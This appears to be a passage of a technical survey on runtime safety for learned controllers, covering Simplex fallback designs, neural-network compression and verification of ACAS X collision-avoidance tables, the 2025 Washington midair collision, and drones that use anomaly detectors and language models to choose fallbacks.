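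A second link works in the opposite direction. The safety layer sends the position of the missed obstacle to the driving software, which may propose a new route before the safety layer brakes. The driving network in the first test could not accept this input, so Bansal and colleagues tried the link in another simulator, where 29 of 39 runs reached their destination. They have not yet tested both links together.

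Safety engineers normally don't let a verified layer rely on unverified outputs. Bansal and colleagues prove that an exception is safe if the output comes from a function that neither feeds into the obstacle detection being protected nor depends on it. Lane detection is such a function, so an error in it is a separate fault. They compare it to failing brakes, which no Simplex design protects against, and argue that a car with wrong lane information is unsafe anyway.

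That argument is weaker when both functions fail together. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane error causes unsafe driving directly, f₂ the probability that an undetected obstacle does so in an unprotected car, and f₃ the probability that a lane error misleads the safety layer. If both faults are present, the risk is f₁ under Perception Simplex and f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁) under Synergistic Simplex. With illustrative values of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5, the risk is 10% under Perception Simplex, about 50% under Synergistic Simplex and 91% for the network alone. Bansal and colleagues call the increase between the two designs marginal, but it is marginal only if lane errors rarely mislead the safety layer. In their test, both functions also belonged to one network and used the same sensor data, so glare or an unusual road surface could plausibly cause both faults at once.

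### Relatives in aircraft

The Boeing 777 uses the same principle in its flight controls. Sha describes a sophisticated normal controller written for the 777 and a secondary controller based on the control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary controller can stabilise. The case for trusting the secondary controller rests on that long service rather than on a full mathematical proof.

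In the F-16 fighter, the complex controller is the human pilot, who may become disoriented or lose consciousness. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System continually predicts the path of an automatic recovery, in which the aircraft rolls level and pulls up hard, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. If further delay would bring the recovery too close to the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot. As in the braking example, the trigger depends on what the fallback can still achieve, not on whether the pilot's current command looks wrong. The system cannot avoid anything missing from the map, such as another aircraft.

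### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee requires a correct estimate of the machine's state. If the car in the braking example checks every 0.1 s and its sensor overstates the distance by 1 m, in the worst case the car hits the obstacle at about 3.2 m/s, even though the monitor has followed its rule exactly. The 2026 robot had a similar problem estimating the curvature of its path, which determined the cells that counted as safe. The software could underestimate sharp bends when it averaged over many points on the path, but when it used few points, noise set off unnecessary interventions.

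The model of the machine's motion must also be correct, or the margin must cover its errors. The real robot's 11.44 m deviation shows what can happen otherwise. Synergistic Simplex also assumes that obstacles stand still. Its proof still holds for a vehicle moving away, but not for a pedestrian who steps into the road.

Finally, the fallback has to work when it is needed. Sha lists three conditions: faults in the complex software must not corrupt the simple component, the simple component must run on time, and it must function correctly despite all the faults the designers assumed. Nesti and colleagues addressed the first two by running the neural network and the safety functions in isolated virtual machines on one chip. Software cannot make up for worn brakes, however, and even a stop that works mechanically may be the wrong response, as with the robotaxis that blocked streets in San Francisco.

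### The charge of excessive caution

Critics object that a Simplex system loses much of the performance its designers wanted from a learned controller. The 2025 robot study supports this objection on the square track, where the fully trained controller averaged 0.73 m/s alone and 0.49 m/s under Simplex. One reason was that the fallback, once active, kept control for at least 12.45 s, the longest time it had needed to settle in the simulations. A conventional path follower with no learned part averaged 0.95 m/s on the same track and strayed at most 0.73 m, compared with 0.71 m for the Simplex system, so the learned controller and its protection were not worth the effort for that task. On the gently curved track, however, the monitor hardly intervened and the system lost negligible speed.

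Several newer designs address this objection. Jäger and colleagues (2026) calculated a separate recoverable set for each range of path curvature. Their monitor combines only the sets that matter for the next few seconds, so a sharp left bend elsewhere on the route does not restrict the robot on a right bend. Control also returns to the main controller as soon as the robot is close enough to its path, without a fixed waiting time.

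In the same study, the robot also had a version with two fallbacks, a slower one that could recover from more situations and a faster one that returned to the path sooner. In the idealised simulation, having both let the main controller stray 0.44 m on average before the monitor intervened, compared with 0.41 m and 0.39 m when it had only one or the other. This small gain came with a new risk. All three violations at a look-ahead of 0.5 s occurred with two fallbacks, and the researchers traced them to direct switches to the faster one during a recovery. Another approach is to leave the fallbacks unchanged and make the normal planner keep several of them available, as a drone described two sections later does.

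The lane information in Synergistic Simplex brought a larger improvement, raising completed routes from one in ten to seven in ten, but it also made the safety layer depend on an unverified network. A faster monitor avoids that dependence. In the braking example, checking every 0.1 s instead of every 2 s lets the learned controller keep control until the car is 40 m closer to the obstacle, without any new assumption about the road or the controller. The fallback still needs room to brake, so even with continuous checks, the learned controller must give up control 10 m from the obstacle unless engineers fit better brakes.

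## Aircraft collision avoidance: a lookup table compressed into small neural networks

Aircraft collision avoidance systems warn a pilot when another aircraft comes too close, and many also advise a manoeuvre. ACAS X, the newest family of these systems, looks up the manoeuvre in a cached rule set, whereas a Simplex monitor only chooses between controllers. The rule set is a table that holds a score for every permitted advisory, or piece of advice, in millions of combinations of position, speed and heading.

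ACAS X succeeds TCAS II, a rule-based system that the United States has required on certain commercial aircraft since 1993. ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, advises pilots to climb or descend. ACAS Xu, for drones, can also advise turns. ACAS Xr is for helicopters.

### Computing the advice in advance

Engineers describe an encounter as a Markov decision process, a model in which the next situation depends only on the current one, the chosen action and chance. Each state s describes the encounter at one moment, and each action a is an advisory. T(s′|s,a) is the probability that state s′ follows state s after advisory a. The cost C(s,a) is very high for a near midair collision, which usually means that two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other. Alerts also have a small cost, because a system that constantly interrupts pilots is of little use.

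An advisory's score is the total cost to expect if the system gives that advisory now and the best one at every later step:

Q(s,a) = C(s,a) + Σ T(s′|s,a) · min Q(s′,a′)

The sum covers every possible next state s′, and the minimum covers every advisory a′ available there. Dynamic programming solves this backwards. It scores the final moment, when the outcome is known, then uses those scores to compute the scores one step earlier, and so on. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) uses the same recursion with rewards instead of costs and adds a factor that discounts future rewards.

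A toy example has three states: a conflict with two steps left, a conflict with one step left, and clear. At each step the system can wait or advise a turn. If it waits, the other aircraft has a 50% chance of turning away by itself. If it advises a turn, the conflict has a 90% chance of ending. The penalty is 100 for a collision and zero for being clear. The last two rows of the table show the effect of lowering the penalty for a turn from 10 to 1.

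| Cost of a turn | Steps left | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of turning | Stored advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | one | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 20 | turn |
| 10 | two | 0.5 × 20 = 10 | 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 12 | wait |
| 1 | one | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 11 | turn |
| 1 | two | 0.5 × 11 = 5.5 | 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2.1 | turn |

The designers trade off alerts against collisions when they set the system's penalties. With a high penalty for turning, the system waits for one step and alerts in only half of all conflicts, and 5% of conflicts end in a collision. With a low penalty, it alerts in every conflict and the collision rate falls to 1%.

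Real tables work the same way but have many more states. Julian and Kochenderfer built VerticalCAS, an open-source system modelled on early versions of ACAS Xa, with about 36 million states. In its transition model, each aircraft has a 50% chance of accelerating at an average rate and a 25% chance of accelerating at each extreme. VerticalCAS penalizes collisions, alerts and undesirable changes of advice, such as telling a pilot to climb and then to descend. A computer solves the process in a few minutes.

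### The table for drones

ACAS Xu flew successfully on a NASA research drone in 2014. The table for its turn advisories has seven inputs:

- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
- the direction of the intruder, relative to the drone's heading
- the intruder's heading, relative to the drone's heading
- the drone's speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft are no longer separated vertically
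- the previous advisory

The previous advisory is an input so that the system does not switch back and forth between left and right. The five possible advisories are clear of conflict, weak turns of 1.5 degrees per second to the left or right, and strong turns of 3 degrees per second to the left or right.

The complete table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers removed grid points where neighbouring scores hardly differ, which left 120 million states with five scores each. At four bytes per score, these 600 million scores take up 2.4 GB, which is still a lot for the limited memory of certified aircraft computers.

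*Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016) replaced the table with a neural network that estimates the five scores from the seven inputs. The network has about 600,000 parameters and needs 2.4 MB, a thousandth of the table's size. Later versions use 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time to vertical conflict. Each has six layers of 50 neurons and about 13,000 parameters, so the total is again about 600,000. The aircraft runs only the network that matches the current situation, which saves computing time.

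A network that gave only the best advisory would be smaller still, but the system also needs each advisory's score. Its sensors cannot locate the intruder exactly, so the software averages each advisory's scores over several possible states, weighted by probability, and chooses the advisory with the best average.

### A training loss that protects the advice

Neural networks usually learn to predict numbers by minimising the squared error, which treats overestimates and underestimates alike. For this table, the direction of an error can change the advice. In the toy example with a high cost for turning, waiting has a cost of 10 and turning has a cost of 12. A network that estimates these costs at 11.2 and 10.8 is off by 1.2 in each case and gives the wrong advice, because turning appears to have the lower cost. Estimates of 8.8 and 13.2 are off by the same amount but give the right advice.

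Julian and colleagues therefore used an asymmetric loss. It penalises the network more heavily for making the best advisory look too expensive or any other advisory look too cheap. Julian and Kochenderfer give an explicit formula for a later version. With e for the error, N for the number of advisories and a constant c, which they set to 40, the penalties are:

| Advisory | Estimated cost | Penalty | With five advisories and an error of 0.1 |
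|---|---|---|---|
| Best | too low | e² | 0.01 |
| Best | too high | c(N − 1)(e² + \|e\|) | 17.6 |
| Any other | too high | e² | 0.01 |
| Any other | too low | c(e² + \|e\|) | 4.4 |

The factor N − 1 compensates for each state having only one best advisory but several others. The added |e| keeps the penalty noticeable for small errors, which can still reverse a close decision.

In the 2016 experiment, a network trained on ordinary squared error reproduced only 72–74% of the table's turn advisories. The asymmetric loss raised this to 90–94%. Across all 120 million states, most of which need no turn, the network's best advisory still differed from the table's in 2.07%, or about 2.5 million.

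### The simulated encounters of 2016

To find out whether these differences mattered, Julian and colleagues simulated more than 1.5 million encounters with sensor noise and weighted each by how likely it is in real airspace. They also tested a second form of compression, which folds the table by merging parts that are similar or mirror images. The folded table below is one of four they made and was built with a fairly high tolerance for differences between the merged parts.

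| | Original table | Folded table | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near midair collisions per 100,000 encounters | 15.5 | 13.0 | 12.7 |
| Encounters with an alert | 55.5% | 65.3% | 53.1% |
| Encounters in which the advice changed direction | 0.74% | 0.68% | 0.69% |
| Storage | over 2 GB | 447 MB | 2.4 MB |

The folded table prevented collisions by alerting more often. The network had about 18% fewer collisions than the original table and also slightly fewer alerts, which is surprising for an approximation. Julian and colleagues attribute this to how the two systems score states between the table's grid points. The original system uses the scores of the nearest point, whereas the network's scores vary smoothly and it sometimes alerts a little earlier. In one simulated encounter, the earlier alert let the drone pass in front of the intruder, while the drone that followed the table turned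 later, tried to switch direction and came too close.

The improvement is therefore a side effect of smoothing, not something the network learned about flying. The researchers add that their encounters are mostly near misses, so the reduction in alerts may not carry over to ordinary traffic.

Evaluating the network took 0.32 ms, about a hundred times as long as a table lookup, though optimised code reduced this to 0.077 ms. Both times are negligible for a system that updates its advice once per second. The compression saves memory but makes the contents harder to check, because an engineer can read any entry in a table but cannot easily predict a network's output between tested points.

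### Proofs about a single output

A simulation covers a finite number of encounters, but verification tools can prove a statement about every input in a region, for example that the network always advises a turn when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. The networks combine weighted sums with a function that replaces negative values with zero, so they behave like linear equations within small regions. A tool called Reluplex searches these regions systematically for an input that violates the statement, and if it finds none, the statement is proved.

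Such a proof covers one evaluation of the network. Avoiding the intruder also depends on how the drone moves and which advisories follow, so a network could pass every check of this kind and still cause a collision ten seconds later.

*Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) uses a property that connects single advisories to the safety of a whole encounter. An advisory is "safeable" if the aircraft can follow it for one second and a stronger or opposite advisory can still prevent a collision afterwards. This resembles the recoverable set in the Simplex design. If a network gives a safeable advisory whenever one exists, an encounter that starts out safeable never ends in a collision, so checking the network's single outputs would be enough to prove the whole encounter safe.

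The networks they trained for VerticalCAS did not have this property. Reluplex found violations in 3,957 of 42,032 regions, or about 9%. Most often, the network advised "clear of conflict" when it should have alerted, typically about seven seconds before the aircraft lost horizontal separation. Some of these violations may be harmless, because the researchers simplified the region boundaries in a way that always enlarged the unsafe side.

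### Proofs about a whole encounter

Julian and Kochenderfer analysed complete encounters from the start. They divided the possible states into cells and used a verification tool, Reluval, to determine every advisory the network might give in each cell. From these advisories and the limits on how the aircraft can move, they computed which cells the encounter could reach one second later. They repeated this until the set of reachable cells stopped changing. If that set contains no collision, the system is safe for any length of time. Each step includes some states that the aircraft could not actually reach, so a proof of safety is reliable, but the method may fail to prove that a safe system is safe.

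With this method, they proved newly trained VerticalCAS networks safe against an intruder in level flight, even if the pilot's acceleration deviated from the expected value by up to 5 ft/s², about a sixth of gravity. The proof failed when the pilot could respond up to three seconds late, because the network kept reversing its advice while the pilot was still following an earlier instruction. Adding a rule that blocks a second reversal restored safety.

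Turns were harder to verify. Verifying HorizontalCAS, a system inspired by ACAS Xu, took 227 hours of processor time even with the aircraft's speeds fixed at 200 and 185 ft/s. The proof guaranteed a separation of 1,046 ft, but only if both aircraft followed their assumed turn rates exactly. To allow deviations of 0.2 degrees per second, the researchers had to reduce the penalty for alerts in the original cost table and train new networks, which then alerted more often. They could not prove safety when the two aircraft were equally fast or when position measurements could be off by 5%.

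Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the 45 ACAS Xu networks by working backwards from collisions. They divided all possible collisions into about 1.27 million small sets and computed where the aircraft must have been one second earlier under each advisory. They then ran the networks on those earlier states, kept only the states in which the networks give that advisory, and repeated the process. If no earlier state remains, the collision is ruled out. If the search reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft (18.5 km) apart, where the system is not yet active, it has found a complete path from a safe start to a collision.

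They rounded the networks' inputs to a grid to keep the number of cases finite. The rounding itself could cause a collision, so they replayed each one with the original networks.

All the assumptions favoured the system. The sensors were perfect, the drone followed every advisory immediately and exactly, both aircraft kept a constant speed, and the intruder flew straight. Real operation is harder in every respect. Nevertheless, the search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the collisions also occurred without rounding. Bak and Tran describe four:

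- A fast intruder comes into range and the networks command a turn at once, but the drone is too slow to get out of the way.
- An intruder approaches from behind while the drone is already moving away from its path. The networks turn the drone back into that path.
- The drone flies at 964 ft/s and the aircraft are at different altitudes at first, with 75 s until they lose vertical separation.
- The intruder flies at only 390 ft/s. A few seconds before the collision, the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, just as the measured direction of the intruder jumps from −180 to +180 degrees. These are the same direction, but the network receives them as opposite extremes.

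The second case is the most worrying because the drone would have been safe without the system. The usual measure, which compares total collisions with and without collision avoidance, can look very good and still hide such cases.

Collisions like these were rare in Bak and Tran's random simulations, occurring in about 17 of every 1.5 million encounters at the same altitude and about one in 20 million when the aircraft started at different altitudes. These are not accident rates for real traffic, because Bak and Tran drew speeds and directions evenly from the whole permitted range. Random testing also reveals little about extreme cases. In 150 million simulated encounters at the same altitude, no collision involved a drone faster than 452 ft/s, but the backward search found one at 882 ft/s.

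Bak and Tran also proved the system safe under narrower conditions, but only with rounded inputs. One proof covers a single pair of speeds, the 200 and 185 ft/s used for HorizontalCAS. The only range of drone speeds they report proving safe is 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s. Even the low end, about 1,100 km/h, is faster than airliners cruise, so this proof has little practical value for drones. It also checks for collisions only once per second, and two aircraft approaching head-on at these speeds could pass through the entire danger zone between checks.

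These collisions involved an early prototype of the neural networks and do not show that ACAS Xa, whose standard specifies tables, is unsafe. Because Bak and Tran examined only the networks, it is unknown whether the compression introduced the errors or the early ACAS Xu table already contained them.

Their method suggests a way to make a compressed table easier to certify. A network with rounded inputs behaves like a large lookup table, so a computer can check its entries one by one. This works only because the networks have so few inputs. The proof for the single pair of speeds took about a minute on a large server, whereas HorizontalCAS had needed 227 processor hours.

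In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) judged that the tools of the time could not verify the networks without rounding over the whole operating range. They proposed a series of easier test problems and a harder variant in which the intruder turns. Simulated collisions were roughly 50 to 75 times as frequent when the intruder held a constant turn as when it flew straight. No advice can guarantee safety against an intruder that is faster than the drone and deliberately steers toward it.

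### The deliberate gap near the ground

TCAS II also has a coverage gap that its designers chose, unlike the unintended errors in the prototype networks. The system gives two kinds of warning. A traffic advisory announces "Traffic. Traffic." and shows the other aircraft on a display. If the danger grows, a resolution advisory tells the pilot to climb or descend. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026) describes Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance that pilots must follow a resolution advisory immediately, even against an air traffic controller's instructions, but may not manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone.

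TCAS II gives no resolution advisories below 1,100 ft above the ground when the aircraft is climbing, or below 900 ft when it is descending. Wagner (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, explains that the designers accepted this to limit nuisance alerts. Aircraft routinely fly close together near an airport, and an unnecessary manoeuvre just before landing is itself risky.

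On January 29, 2025, a regional jet approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided with an Army helicopter, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. According to the NTSB's final report, the jet's crew received a traffic advisory 20 s before the collision, at 448 ft above the ground. The helicopter was about one nautical mile away, and the two aircraft were closing at about 200 knots. Above 900 ft, the jet's collision avoidance system could also have issued a command to climb or descend, but at this altitude it issued none. The jet's controls moved sharply to raise the nose only about one second before the impact.

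The other safeguards failed in the same half minute. An automatic alert warned the controller 26 s before the collision, and he asked the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight. He then told them to pass behind the jet, but one of the helicopter pilots was pressing the transmit button, which blocked part of the message.

The accident had more important causes than the inhibited advisories. NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* begins its probable cause with the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway approach, and with too much reliance on pilots seeing and avoiding each other. It lists the limits of the alerting systems on both aircraft as a contributing factor. But collision avoidance is meant as a last resort, and TCAS II worked as its designers intended.

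ACAS Xa could not have issued a manoeuvre command (resolution advisory) either, because it has the same altitude limits as TCAS II. In a simulation of the accident, it gave the traffic advisory eight seconds earlier than TCAS II. When the investigators lowered the limit for resolution advisories to 300 ft, the simulated risk of a near midair collision fell by more than 90%. The jet was still at 313 ft just over a second before the impact, so with that limit its system could have issued commands throughout the final approach. A developmental version of ACAS Xr in the helicopter reduced the simulated risk by more than 50%, even with the old limits in the jet. Wagner's presentation does not estimate how many nuisance alerts a 300 ft limit would cause, so we cannot judge whether the reduction in risk would justify them.

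By January 2026, the FAA had approved the standards for ACAS Xa, but those for ACAS Xr were still in development. The NTSB recommended that the FAA require the appropriate version of ACAS X on new aircraft that must carry TCAS, and that airlines retrofit existing ones. It also asked the FAA to study lower altitude limits and, if they prove safe, to require them on all these aircraft. The ALERT Act, introduced in Congress in February, would require the study but leave the next step to a rulemaking committee. The NTSB objected that this does not fully implement its recommendations.

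A group at RTCA, the organisation that writes the technical standards, has since begun to examine lower limits. For that group, Rorie and Sadler showed pilots airline scenarios with existing and modified alerts (*Low Altitude RA Virtual Pilot Tabletop*, 2026). All of the pilots wanted lower limits, as long as nuisance alerts near the ground do not increase significantly.

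## A drone with a fast anomaly detector and a slow language model

A collision avoidance table holds positions, speeds and headings, so it cannot represent a fire on the roof where a drone is about to land. Engineers could add a fire detector, but they cannot list every unusual thing a drone may encounter. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called AESOP that stores what a robot has seen in normal operation and raises an alarm when a new scene resembles none of it. A large language model then decides whether the robot needs a fallback, and which one. The model takes seconds to reply, so the flight planner has to keep the fallbacks within reach until then.

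### Scoring a scene by its similarity to past ones

An object detector turns the camera image into a list of objects, with details such as "on the red box" or "on the ground". Software inserts this list into a short text that also describes the robot and its current task. The text then goes to an embedding model, a language model that outputs a vector of numbers instead of text. Texts with similar meanings produce vectors that point in similar directions.

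Before deployment, engineers run the embedding model on records of normal operation and store the vectors. Together with a threshold, these vectors form a cached rule set, although they contain no advice, only examples of normal scenes. At run time, the system compares the new vector a with each stored vector b by cosine similarity:

similarity = a·b / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In the simplest version, the system keeps only the current scene's highest similarity to any stored scene, and a low value means that the current scene is unlike all of them.

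To set the threshold, engineers compare each stored vector with all the others and choose a value that a fixed share of normal scenes, usually 95%, would pass. Suppose this puts the threshold at 0.90. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. The three stored scenes are a clear helipad (1, 0), a helipad with a parked van (0.96, 0.28) and a helipad with one bird (0.8, 0.6).

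| New scene | Vector | Similarity to clear helipad | Similarity to van | Similarity to one bird | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helipad on fire | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.28 | 0.60 | alarm |
| Helipad with a balloon | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.80 | alarm |
| Helipad with a flock of birds | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.96 | no alarm |

The harmless balloon sets off an alarm because it is unfamiliar. The detector measures only novelty, and the language model then judges whether the object is dangerous. The flock is dangerous, but it resembles a single bird so closely that the detector doesn't flag it, and the language model never receives the case. Sinha and colleagues report this confusion as a real difficulty for their detector when the cache contains too few other flying objects.

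A threshold at 95% also means that about 5% of normal scenes set off the alarm. A drone that checks ten scenes per second would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average, although the alarms would come in bunches because successive images look alike. Each alarm slows the drone and triggers a query to the language model. For their tests with a real drone, Sinha and colleagues instead used examples of anomalies to set the threshold so that the detector caught at least 90% of them.

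### A small embedding model against GPT-4

The researchers compared nine embedding models with OpenAI's GPT-4 on written scenes from three settings: a warehouse robot, a self-driving taxi and an air taxi that takes off vertically. The air taxi setting was the hardest and had 18,400 scenes. GPT-4 labeled each scene as normal or anomalous, either immediately or after reasoning about each object.

| Air taxi scenes | Accuracy at detecting anomalies |
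|---|---|
| MPNet, an embedding model with 110 million parameters | 93% |
| Mistral, an embedding model with 7 billion parameters | 94% |
| GPT-4, answering at once | 75% |
| GPT-4, after reasoning | 86% |

MPNet did this well only when the cache contained nearly all the normal concepts, such as "helipad" or "icy helipad". Accuracy rose steadily with the share of normal concepts in the cache, but adding more scenes of the same kinds improved it less and less.

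The result is stronger evidence that a record of normal operation helps than that a small model is better. The embedding models could compare each scene with that record, while GPT-4 had only a description of the robot and its task. Sinha and colleagues considered it unrealistic to give GPT-4 the whole record because of how little text it could process at once. Newer models can process considerably more.

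MPNet also did worse on images. In a driving simulator, it missed 31% of anomalies, such as a stop sign printed on a billboard or a truck carrying traffic lights, while Mistral missed 5%. MPNet's accuracy fell as scenes contained more objects. But MPNet takes 0.028 s per scene on the drone's onboard computer, compared with 0.32 s for Mistral.

The researchers obtained even these figures only after correcting the object detector's errors by hand. Without these corrections, Mistral's accuracy was at best 70%. The detector described some ordinary simulated stop signs as "an image of a stop sign", which made them look like the billboard. New surroundings also caused errors. When the researchers removed from the cache all the routes on which anomalies occurred, Mistral's false-positive rate rose from 5% to 19%. For CLIP, a model that embeds the image directly, it rose from 5% to 57%, probably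 because unfamiliar streets look different even when nothing on them is unusual.

### Judging whether an unfamiliar scene is dangerous

After an alarm, the language model must separate harmless oddities from hazards. For the air taxi, a plane on a known flight path was harmless and a fighter jet was not. Size mattered more here than in detecting anomalies, and the OpenAI models clearly outperformed the much smaller Llama 2:

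| Model | Dangerous anomalies dismissed | Harmless anomalies that led to a fallback | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 48% | 46% | 52% |
| GPT-3.5, answering at once | 3% | 54% | 73% |
| GPT-3.5, after reasoning | 18% | 28% | 77% |
| GPT-4, answering at once | 35% | 6% | 79% |
| GPT-4, after reasoning | 11% | 10% | 90% |

Llama 2 did little better than chance. Reasoning improved both OpenAI models, but GPT-4 still dismissed one dangerous anomaly in nine. GPT-4 made no errors on the warehouse scenes, which were easier. These models are several generations old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

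The test covered only the choice between continuing and falling back. It did not measure whether a model picks the right fallback from several, as the drone must.

### Keeping the fallbacks within reach

Engineers give the drone a set of recovery regions, such as a landing field or a holding zone, in which it can remain indefinitely. Its planner uses model predictive control, which means that it computes a path for the next T time steps, carries out the first step and then plans again. At every step, the planner computes one path to the drone's goal and one to each fallback that is still available. Two conditions link these paths:

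- All of them begin with the same first step, so a move toward the goal never cuts off the fallbacks.
- The fallback paths also share their first K steps, where K is the longest time the language model may take to reply.

When the anomaly detector raises an alarm, the planner freezes the list of fallbacks and sends it to the language model with a description of the scene. While waiting for the reply, the drone may continue toward its goal only as long as it can still reach every fallback on the list. In practice it usually slows down. After the reply, it either resumes the flight or follows the path to the chosen fallback.

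A simplified case shows why the drone slows down. It is midway between two landing fields, one 3 m behind it and one 3 m ahead. It can fly at 1.5 m/s and must reach a field within 4 s of the alarm. If the reply may take 1.5 s, the drone has 2.5 s left, enough to fly 3.75 m. It must be within 3.75 m of both fields when the reply arrives, so it can advance by no more than 0.75 m, an average of 0.5 m/s. A planner that ignores the delay would fly on at full speed and be 5.25 m from the field behind it, which it would reach a second too late.

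If the reply may take 2 s, the drone has to hover exactly midway between the two fields. If the reply may take longer, the drone cannot keep both within reach. It must commit to one field while it waits, and the language model can then only confirm that field or let the flight continue.

Sinha and colleagues prove a theorem about this planner. Provided that a valid set of paths exists at the start and every reply arrives within K steps, the theorem guarantees three things:

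- The drone always respects its physical limits and the constraints on where it may fly.
- At least one fallback is reachable at all times.
- If the language model chooses a fallback, the drone is in that region no later than T + 1 steps after the alarm and can stay there.

The proof shows that if the drone has a valid plan now, it will have one at the next step. After the drone takes a step, the rest of each planned path is still valid, and the planner only needs to add one step at the end. Such a step always exists because the drone can stay in a recovery region once it is there.

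The theorem guarantees that the drone can reach a recovery region, but it assumes that every such region is safe. It still holds if the language model sends the drone to a burning roof, or if that roof is the only one within reach. The guarantee applies only when the detector raises an alarm. It also assumes an accurate model of the drone's motion, and that assumption failed for the real robot in the Simplex tests.

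### Recovery in 500 simulated flights

The researchers simulated 500 flights to measure the effect of planning for the delay. In each flight, a dangerous anomaly appeared after 1 to 4 s. The drone had four possible landing zones: two grassy fields, a rooftop and a car park. The researchers allowed 1.5 s for the language model's reply and counted a flight as a success if the drone reached the zone the model had chosen.

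AESOP succeeded in 100% of flights. A naive planner, which looked for a path to a fallback only after the language model replied, succeeded in 15%. The planner from *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* maintained fallback paths throughout the flight but ignored the model's delay, and it succeeded in 23%. It kept flying toward the goal while it waited for the reply, so the set of reachable zones changed. In one example, the language model chose a field that was within reach when the alarm sounded but out of reach by the time the reply arrived, and the drone crash-landed outside every safe zone.

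The perfect score mostly confirms the theorem, because every reply met the time limit. It is also partly due to AESOP offering the language model only zones that the drone can still reach after the delay, whereas the naive planner treats all zones as always reachable. A flight also counted as a success even if a different zone would have been better. The experiment provides good evidence that a planner must account for the delay, but no evidence about the quality of the language model's decisions.

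### Replies slower than assumed

The 1.5 s figure came from another study's measurements of GPT-4. Sinha and colleagues also timed replies to their own prompts, and GPT-3.5 with reasoning took 3.1 s on average, while GPT-4 with reasoning took 18.9 s. In the simplified example, a limit of 3.1 s would leave the drone only one field, and 18.9 s would be almost five times the whole planning horizon.

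For the tests with a real drone, the researchers sent 500 queries to GPT-3.5 and set K to 4.3 s, the time within which 95% of the replies arrived. They also lengthened the horizon from 4 to 10 s and limited the drone to 1 m/s. GPT-4 would have been too slow even for the longer horizon, so the drone relied on GPT-3.5, which had dismissed 18% of dangerous anomalies in the written test, compared with 11% for GPT-4.

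The drone's task was to land on a red box. When another drone was already on it, the drone diverted to a blue box, and when both boxes were occupied, it flew to a holding zone. An unfamiliar keyboard on the ground triggered the anomaly detector, but the language model correctly classified it as harmless and the drone landed as planned. These demonstrations covered only a few situations and did not measure reliability.

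No reply exceeded 4.3 s in these flights, but about one in twenty can be expected to. Over ten alarms, the chance of at least one late reply is about 40% if delays are independent. The theorem does not apply when a reply is late, and Sinha and colleagues left what the drone should do in that case to future work. Newer models have not made the time limit easier to meet, since every model in RT-Safe took longer than 4.3 s on average at its default setting.

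### Preparing before the alarm: FORTRESS

Another way to deal with a slow model is to consult it before anything goes wrong. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called FORTRESS that does this. During normal operation, FORTRESS prepares and stores two things.

The first is a list of places the drone can go. Engineers write general strategies, such as landing on an empty flat roof. From time to time, a vision-language model marks matching points in the camera image, and depth measurements are used to convert them into coordinates. Each query takes 5.8 s on average, which does no harm during normal flight.

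The second is a list of dangers. A language model receives a description of the surroundings and lists failure modes under short labels, such as "Near Human", "High Temperature" or "Worker Injury". This takes 3.7 to 15.7 s, depending on the model. An embedding model converts each failure mode into a vector, and the system measures its distance (one minus the cosine similarity) from descriptions of safe scenes. The system then sets a distance threshold for each failure mode that nearly all the safe scenes exceed.

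For example, suppose that 95% of safe scenes have a distance of at least 0.30 from "Worker Injury". A ladder at a distance of 0.41 then counts as safe, and a person on a ladder at 0.22 counts as a hazard. These distances are invented, but in a room under construction, a four-legged robot called ANYmal treated people and ladders as safe individually and flagged a person standing on a ladder, whom it might have knocked off.

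After an alarm, the system checks the objects near each possible path in about 0.011 s. A planner then looks for a path that leads to one of the stored places and keeps a set distance from every hazard and obstacle. This takes 1.28 s on average. If the planner finds no safe path, it tries another stored place or another strategy. Ganai and colleagues prove that the robot stays clear of the flagged areas if the planner enlarges them by more than the robot's greatest deviation from its path. The proof assumes that the system has flagged the right areas.

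The flagging test compared embedding models using about ten failure modes with larger models that answered directly whether a scene was safe. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of dangerous scenes flagged and the share of safe scenes left unflagged.

| Method | Boat, written scenes | Car, written scenes | ANYmal, real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure modes with Voyage AI embeddings | 97% | 89% | 73% |
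| Failure modes with OpenAI embeddings | 81% | 90% | 66% |
| Failure modes with Qwen2 embeddings | 72% | 78% | 90% |
| o3-mini, asked directly | 83% | 83% | 87% |
| o4-mini, asked directly | 76% | 86% | 85% |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 76% | 61% | 64% |

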